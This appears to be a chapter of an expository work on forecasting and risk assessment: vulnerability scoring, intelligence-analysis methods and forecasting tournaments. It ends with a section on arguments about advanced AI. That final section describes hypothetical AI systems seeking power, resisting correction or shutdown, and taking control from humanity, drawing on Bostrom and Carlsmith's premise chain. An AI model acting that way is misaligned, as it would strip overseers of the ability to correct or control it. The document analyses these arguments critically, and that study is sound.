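| CVSS severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

Using the prediction score instead of the severity rule would have cut a company's work by a factor of about 21, but it would have left open 37 per cent of the flaws that attackers used, rather than 18 per cent. A company with more staff could lower the 10 per cent threshold to fix more of these flaws. The results also include only detected attacks.

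FIRST released a fourth version of the model in March 2025. Two months later, in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper for the US standards agency NIST, Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring warned that the scores can be too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. They proposed a second measure to help correct this, but said they needed industry data to test how well it worked.

Attackers could respond to the scores by switching to flaws that defenders have left unfixed. But the model's makers would soon see this in new attack records and could refit the model, whereas the bioterrorism assessment had almost no data on attacks. Even an accurate score gives only the chance that someone, somewhere, will exploit a flaw. A company still has to judge whether it will be a target and how much harm a successful attack would do.

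## Intelligence analysis: written techniques and numerical forecasts, 1964–2026

Intelligence agencies have to judge the hidden plans of governments and attackers, and they have traditionally done so in prose. Reformers have given analysts written procedures for weighing evidence, usually without probabilities, and have also asked for probabilities without explaining how to reach them. Because researchers have tested these reforms separately, intelligence analysis offers evidence about structure and numbers individually, whereas a reactor risk model combines the two.

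### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had understood it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance of an attack.

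Kent and a colleague then proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

The table has no phrase for a chance between zero and 2 per cent, although the chances of most disasters fall in that range. Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to use it without adjectives. He also noticed that a correct phrase can mislead when the stakes are high. Calling a 30 per cent chance of something dangerous "unlikely" makes a serious risk sound unimportant.

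Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. One accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Others could also argue that many readers would miss the exact meaning, as Kent admitted. He gave up on an official vocabulary. A survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

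Such a misunderstanding preceded the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that American military chiefs privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

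In 2002 the US intelligence agencies used similarly vague language about Iraq. Their claim that all key parts of its biological weapons programme were active began with "we judge". Friedman and colleagues point out that this phrase implies only that a statement is likely to be true, so it could mean any probability from slightly above 50 per cent to near certainty. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no active programme.

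Significant evidence came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of working on biological weapons, as Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. An analyst who believed him might have written "90 per cent", so using a number would not have corrected the main error.

Reformers therefore also tried to change how analysts weigh evidence. A 2004 US law required agencies to use structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures for disciplining an analyst's reasoning. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami write in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, with little effort to test them.

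### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

One of the best-known techniques is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. He wanted to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and neglect evidence against it.

Suppose satellite photographs show a new chemical plant. The analyst first lists the possible explanations, in this case that the plant makes nerve gas or that it makes pesticide, and then lists the evidence. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and rates how well it fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

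| Evidence | Nerve gas | Pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| The plant imports chemicals that both products need | +1 | +1 |
| Soldiers guard the plant | +2 | −1 |
| Local farmers buy pesticide from it | −1 | +2 |
| A defector reports seeing nerve gas there | +2 | −2 |
| Sum of negative ratings only | −1 | −3 |

The analyst removes the imports, which fit both explanations equally well, and adds up only the negative ratings. Nerve gas has less evidence against it, so it ranks first. The analyst then checks whether this result depends on a few critical items. Without the defector's report, both explanations tie at −1. This check could have helped with Curveball if someone had thought to doubt him. Finally, the analyst reports the conclusion and lists future signs that could change it.

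The scoring rule ignores all evidence in favour of a hypothesis. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four items strongly for it and one strongly against it scores −2. It ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one item weakly against it, which scores −1. The rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it. A single report rarely refutes a claim about one factory the way one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

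Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also reverse the ranking. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A, giving it a score of −5, and that three items count more heavily against B. An analyst who readily uses −2 rates all three items −2, which gives B −6, and prefers A. One who rates two of them −2 and the other −1 gives B −5, a tie. One who reserves −2 for extreme cases rates all three −1, which gives B −3, and prefers B.

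ACH also does not require analysts to consider the base rate, meaning how often an explanation has proved true in comparable cases. Suppose that only 1 in 100 such plants makes nerve gas. Suppose also that, compared with a pesticide plant, a nerve gas plant is four times as likely to have soldiers, half as likely to sell pesticide, and ten times as likely to be the subject of a report like the defector's. If these items of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds of nerve gas by 4 × 0.5 × 10 = 20, from 1:99 to 20:99. That is a probability of 17 per cent, even though the matrix ranks nerve gas first.

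The technique also doesn't tell analysts how to treat related evidence. If a second report only repeats the defector's story, an analyst may add another row and count the story twice. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent.

### Experiments on ACH

Mandel and colleagues ran a randomised test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. The other half could use any method they liked and received the training afterwards.

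The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts received 12 clues about the man and were told how common each feature was in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities, assuming the clues were independent within each tribe.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
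|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between a clue's rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have been wrong by 33 points on average. The analysts without ACH were somewhat more accurate, but if the technique made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The ACH group was much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not make its probabilities more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect the method draws attention to individual pieces of evidence but combines them badly.

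The researchers also checked how well the analysts ranked the explanations, which a defender could say is ACH's aim, rather than assigning exact probabilities. The correlation between the analysts' ranking and the correct one averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined what the 50 analysts wrote while working. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. Most counted evidence in favour of each hypothesis, which they were supposed to ignore. In the other group, 80 per cent drew up a similar matrix without instruction. The experiment therefore mostly compared the official procedure with analysts' own versions of it, and shows little about whether a matrix is better than unaided intuition.

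Critics could also object that real analysts rarely get exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, six cases with vaguer evidence. Each case included a background check that used words such as "likely", and reports from two informants with official reliability ratings. Participants judged whether the suspect in each case, accused of graffiti, was a gang member or a street artist.

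These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another. Participants had first stated the probability they attached to each phrase and rating. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent, thinks an informant of unknown reliability is right 55 per cent of the time, and trusts a top-rated informant 95 per cent of the time. If the background check and the first informant point to a street artist but the top-rated informant points to a gang member, those figures imply an 84 per cent chance of a gang member.

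ACH did not bring people's answers closer to the probabilities implied by their own readings of the evidence. With or without it, their answers stayed much too close to 50 per cent. In both groups, the probabilities people gave the two alternatives added up to more than 100 per cent. Some cases were mirror images, with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped, so the answers should have mirrored each other. They missed this by 22 points on average with ACH and by 18 without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. ACH therefore did not improve consistency and may reduce it.

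By the early 2020s, six experiments had tested the full technique. Researchers who reviewed them concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, and they advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel worked on three of the six, but other researchers have also failed to find much benefit. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence exercise. In a Dutch-led experiment with 191 law students, using ACH did not change how likely they thought it was that a suspect was guilty.

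Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. Psychologists gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to show how they weighed evidence. About 66 per cent considered evidence both for and against each hypothesis, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 per cent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, nearly all of those who considered both kinds changed their conclusion appropriately, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did.

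The table's layout may also matter. In a related experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in one of three forms. Those who saw a table with each hypothesis in its own row were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw a paragraph of text or the standard ACH matrix adopted by agencies, which has hypotheses in columns.

### What defenders of structured techniques can still claim

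Stephen Coulthart reviewed twelve structured techniques in 2017 and concluded that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) was effective and had a credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy. One of them, with only 24 participants spread over four conditions, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but had no effect on analysts.

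Defenders also argue that laboratory problems are too tidy. Mandel and colleagues accept that real evidence is messier, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should work on a harder one. Their reply applies only to combining evidence, because the researchers supplied all the hypotheses. Participants could not benefit from ACH's first step, looking for explanations that nobody has considered. For a new technology, finding missing possibilities may matter more than combining the evidence for known ones.

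Participants in these tests also worked alone, whereas Heuer valued the matrix partly because it shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. A fault tree does this too, and a table may be worth using for this reason even if it does not improve one person's judgement.

In 2021, Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues tested a looser approach that let people choose the help they needed instead of following a fixed sequence. They reported better reasoning with this approach. The structured technique they compared it with had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, so the experiment did not directly test ACH. Better reasoning in a written report also does not guarantee a more accurate conclusion.

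### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues obtained much larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. They first made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100 per cent. If an analyst gives four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set that adds up to 100. This method reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13.

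They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points. Together the two steps removed 61 per cent of the original error, and averaging the answers of as few as three analysts achieved much of the gain.

The corrected judgements were less informative than these figures make them look. Someone who ignored every clue and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been wrong by about 14 points, roughly as accurate as the typical corrected analyst. Someone who only copied the tribes' population shares would have been wrong by about 10 points on the researchers' answer key, almost as accurate as all 50 analysts combined.

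Averaging even random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averaging pulls the answers towards 25 per cent each. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not, so the analysts had some useful information, though each one's errors mostly hid it.

People who assess new technologies can make the same correction. If experts give separate probabilities for every way a project could end, someone can check that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. This requires a complete list of outcomes that do not overlap, but no accident record.

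### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting tournaments

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts on real events over almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 experts usually considered three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. According to Collins, they rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

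The experts did barely better than chance, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, did worse than chance, while "foxes", who drew on many ideas, did a little better. Simple statistical rules also outperformed most experts, as Meehl's evidence on formulas would suggest.

Hedgehogs were especially slow to learn from surprises. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19 per cent. If the evidence should have moved an expert from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, a typical fox would have moved to 56 and a typical hedgehog only to 72.

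Tetlock also tried scenario exercises, which many organisations use to make planners more open-minded. Experts imagined in detail how different futures could come about. They then rated many of the futures as more likely, so the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was stronger in foxes, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine each future. Earlier experiments on the conjunction fallacy had shown that detail can make a single story persuasive, and Tetlock's exercises suggest that several detailed stories can make a whole set of dangers look too likely.

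After the failure over Iraq, the US intelligence agencies set up a research agency, IARPA, which ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. The tournaments produced hundreds of thousands of forecasts, and researchers can score many of them together. This helps to answer people who doubt that a probability can mean anything for an event that happens only once, an objection Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*.

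The winning team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and randomly assigned some to work in teams and some to an hour of training on base rates, common biases and how to extrapolate trends. The training improved their scores, and the improvement lasted. Each year the project also identified the most accurate 2 per cent as "superforecasters". They generally remained more accurate than others in later years, so luck is unlikely to explain most of their success.

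The project combined forecasts by giving more weight to forecasters with good records and then moving the average further from 50 per cent. Suppose five people each give an event a 70 per cent chance because each knows a different fact in its favour. Together, the five facts justify a forecast above 70 per cent, but the plain average is still 70.

These forecasters could use any method and did not have to build event trees or fill in matrices. Superforecasters typically adapted their approach to each question. Their success is good evidence for stating probabilities, scoring forecasts and combining opinions, but not for using formal models.

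### Rounding numbers to words

Friedman and colleagues used the tournament to test whether precise probabilities contain real information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions to match different ways of writing about uncertainty. Writing "we judge" only separates likely from unlikely, which gives two categories. Stating low, moderate or high confidence gives three, and official American guidance uses seven, with phrases such as "very likely".

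Each forecast moved to the middle of its category. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95 per cent chance to events that happen 95 per cent of the time, for an expected Brier score of 0.0475. With three categories, the forecast becomes 83 per cent and the score worsens by 29 per cent. With two, the forecast becomes 75 per cent and the score worsens by 84 per cent. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the questions.

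| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Loss with seven official phrases | Loss with three confidence levels | Loss with "we judge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Questions on which the superforecasters had almost perfect scores inflate their average losses, but their median loss with "we judge" was still 142 per cent. The best forecasters lose the most because more of the detail in their numbers is informative.

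Friedman and colleagues' rounding test is the most direct evidence against dismissing numerical judgements as false precision. Rounding made even the forecasts of untrained people working alone less accurate. Education, mathematical ability and thinking style predicted little about who could use fine distinctions well. Training, teamwork and practice were better predictors, though people who answered more questions also gave the researchers more data for detecting a loss of accuracy.

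Rounding everyone's forecasts to the seven official phrases worsened the average Brier score by only about 0.001, so a carefully defined vocabulary keeps nearly all the accuracy of ordinary forecasters' numbers. In practice, using words reduces accuracy by more than this, because the calculation assumes that writers and readers attach the same number to each phrase, and Kent's colleagues did not.

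Some very low and very high numbers were falsely precise. Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast from 0 to 14 per cent to the middle of that range, about 7 per cent. On the typical question, this made the forecasters as a whole 0.5 per cent more accurate, or 7.5 per cent with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The average Brier score still got worse, and superforecasters lost a good deal of accuracy. But many ordinary forecasters who wrote 1 or 2 per cent would have been more accurate if they had written 7 per cent.

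In survey experiments, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This counts against the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. However, having to produce the numbers themselves made participants more overconfident, especially those who judged poorly. An agency that asks for probabilities therefore also needs to train its analysts and score their forecasts.

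### How accurate intelligence reports are

Professional analysts did badly on the four-tribe problem but seem to do much better in their real work. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. They erred mainly by being too cautious. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted, and moving the probabilities further from 50 per cent corrected much of the error.

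Unlike analysts who are too cautious, experts in many elicitation studies were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. A correction that improves cautious analysts' forecasts would make overconfident engineers' forecasts worse. Assessors need a record of past forecasts to know which correction to apply, and those who work on new technologies usually lack one.

Most intelligence reports contain no numerical probabilities to score, so Lehner and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, asked readers what probability the text seemed to imply. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used this approach to compare the accuracy of prose reports with that of numerical forecasts.

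One study compared 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports with forecasts on the same questions from a classified prediction market, where participants trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a combined probability. Experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market read the reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those estimates.

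Mandel's reply, *Too soon to tell* (2019), disputes what this result means. The five analysts who read the reports each gave a personal forecast on the same questions before inferring probabilities from the reports. The inferred probabilities correlated strongly with the personal forecasts, so the scores may not have measured what the reports' writers believed. The personal forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, although each analyst made them alone, so the market's advantage may owe little to the wisdom of crowds.

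This objection weakens the case for the market more than it supports prose. If five experienced analysts cannot read a report's forecast without mixing in their own forecasts, a president probably cannot either. The study does not show whether the reports' writers judged badly or only wrote unclearly. An agency could find out by having writers privately record a probability for each forecast before publishing it.

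### From months to rare disasters

The tournament forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped about as much at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but they had no forecasts spanning many years. The questions also concerned only future events. They expected judgments about the present, such as whether Iraq had weapons at the time, to be easier, but could not test this.

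Tetlock's project is a rare test of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997 experts estimated the chances that countries' borders or nuclear status would change, and the last of these questions closed in 2022. *Long range subjective probability*, which reports the results, uses subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Expertise can therefore improve some forecasts made decades ahead. But these experts could study earlier cases of both kinds of change, which forecasters cannot do for an accident in the first machine of its type.

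It is also hard to test whether a rare event was given the right probability. The prediction company Hypermind analysed 1,141 of its own markets from 2014 to 2026. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error of less than 1 percentage point when forecasts are grouped into 5-point bands. That is impressive for elections, but an error of 1 percentage point is 100 times as large as a risk of 1 in 10,000.

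Superforecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability between 0 and 100 per cent. This does not show that they, or anyone else, can tell a danger of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. More forecasts would do little to settle this, for the same reason that accident-free years are weak evidence that a reactor is safe.

Forecasters can get more feedback by predicting the steps that lead to a disaster, such as next year's pump failures, missed inspections and losses of grid power. Scoring those forecasts would show whose judgement to trust on the common steps, as Cooke's test questions do. A panel would still need a model, or an argument in prose, to judge the risk of a meltdown from those steps.

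## Arguments and scenarios about advanced AI, 2014–2026

### The case in prose

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether advanced AI will end human control of the world, because it could happen only once. The people who warned of this danger made their case in prose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad counts the book among the leading defences of the concern.

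Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He also argued that most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal otherwise. A very capable machine with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

This thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing but would not make it try to win. But Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Intelligence and good goals might still tend to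 go together in the machines people actually build.

Other writers argued by analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer how they build AI. Bostrom used numbers, for instance to show that computer chips switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Such figures make it plausible that machines could outdo brains, but a reader could accept all of this and still put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or at 90 per cent.

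### Six premises multiplied together

Carlsmith's report sets out the argument as a chain of six premises about what will happen by 2070. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. The final premise refers to an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

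The last two columns show what happens if every probability is ten percentage points higher (up to 100 per cent) or lower.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 30% |
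| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.7% | 1.6% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them does not require the premises to be independent. But adding ten percentage points to each probability more than doubles the result, and the results in the two outer columns differ by a factor of eight. Few people could explain why a premise about 2070 should have a probability of 65 per cent rather than 75.

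Carlsmith acknowledged that high and low values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and that the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood and the considerations in mind at the time. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which had changed.

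Readers can replace one number in the chain and keep the rest, so someone who now regards the first premise as settled gets about 8 per cent. The chain also gave later researchers a way to sort evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a closely related list of claims and adds one about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

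### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Carlsmith discusses three ways this could happen.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that safe AI is hard to build, and that humanity loses control 60 per cent of the time if it is hard and 10 per cent of the time if it is easy. The overall chance of losing control is then 30 per cent. The chance that safe AI is hard to build and humanity loses control is 40 per cent times 60 per cent, or 24 per cent, but someone who uses the overall 30 per cent in place of the 60 gets 12 per cent.

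People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the overall estimate as premises are added. If no premise is given more than 90 per cent, the estimate can't exceed about 35 per cent with ten premises or about 12 per cent with twenty.

Finally, the disaster might happen even if a premise is false. For example, developers might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, so he treats the 5 per cent as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. Reactor models have the same completeness uncertainty.

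On the other two, Carlsmith replies that a short argument or a direct guess can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. That is fair, because people readily overrate a detailed story when they don't have to multiply the probabilities of its steps. Carlsmith also redid the estimate with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the versions consistent. Under support theory, we would expect a newcomer's answers to change with the wording.

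Critics could put their own figures into the shorter version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called 5 per cent much too low and gave his own probabilities for nearly the same three steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
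| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones bring about an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | About 77% |

The two totals differ by a factor of about 17. Disagreement about when the technology will arrive contributes a factor of only 1.3, and disagreement about how hard it is to build safely contributes 2.7. The last step contributes nearly 5, because Soares expected governments and companies to respond incompetently even to clear warnings. If two people had shared only their totals of 5 and 77 per cent, they might have spent their time arguing about the pace of AI research.

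Soares also thought the chain ran the wrong way, because survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. A writer can therefore make either outcome look unlikely by splitting it into a series of required steps. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's announcement of the work, suspected that the fallacy explained their different estimates, and worried about a habit of publishing figures for AI risk that were too low. The decomposition showed clearly where the disagreement was, but it gave no reason to trust 5 per cent over 77 per cent, and a product of six numbers can look more like a measurement than a single guess does.

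### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked for the final probability directly in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

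The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

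The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people who disagreed even more. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group of experts gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found should narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Again, neither group changed its estimate much.

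By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI results that came sooner than most participants expected: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

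| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four tests were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They are not independent, because faster general progress in AI contributed to all four results, so the evidence for the experts is closer to one surprise than to four.

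The AI experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and were closer to the truth, but this does not show that they understood their subject better. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, and that happened to be right for AI.

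The two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that predicts no change or one that continues the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long run than those who did badly. The superforecasters' record therefore doesn't support their estimate of 0.38 per cent. Their errors about AI progress don't refute it, because a person can expect fast progress and still think that people will keep control of AI.

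Both groups have since changed their expectations. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed that spring expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than the panel had expected nine months earlier. Experts outside the tournament had also forecast much slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

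### AI 2027 and its timeline model

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, combines a story with a model. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which they slow down. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started again. They called it one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach general human-level ability, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

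A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that the detail will make it more convincing. The forecasting model was meant to show where the dates came from. One version started from time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. The forecasters estimated the time horizon an AI would need to outdo the best programmers, and how quickly horizons would double.

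They also allowed the doublings to speed up, and this assumption can dominate the answer. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after that time, whatever it was at the start. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

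| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |

Starting from a capability level 60 times lower delays the predicted date by two and a half years if the doubling time is constant, but by about eight months if doubling accelerates. The data on what AI can do today therefore matter much less than the choice of curve.

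A computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal made this curve a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal found the reasons given for the accelerating curve conceptually flawed, the graphs unjustified and important variables missing, and objected most to people basing life decisions on toy models. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked a draft of the critique and released an improved model shortly before it was published in June, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

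The modellers replied that their model was still the least bad available, and that publishing it let others see where the dates came from and criticise them. This defence has some force, because titotal could examine some 300 lines of code in detail, which nobody can do with a hunch. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to the critique, mentions running the code with the chance of accelerating growth set to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

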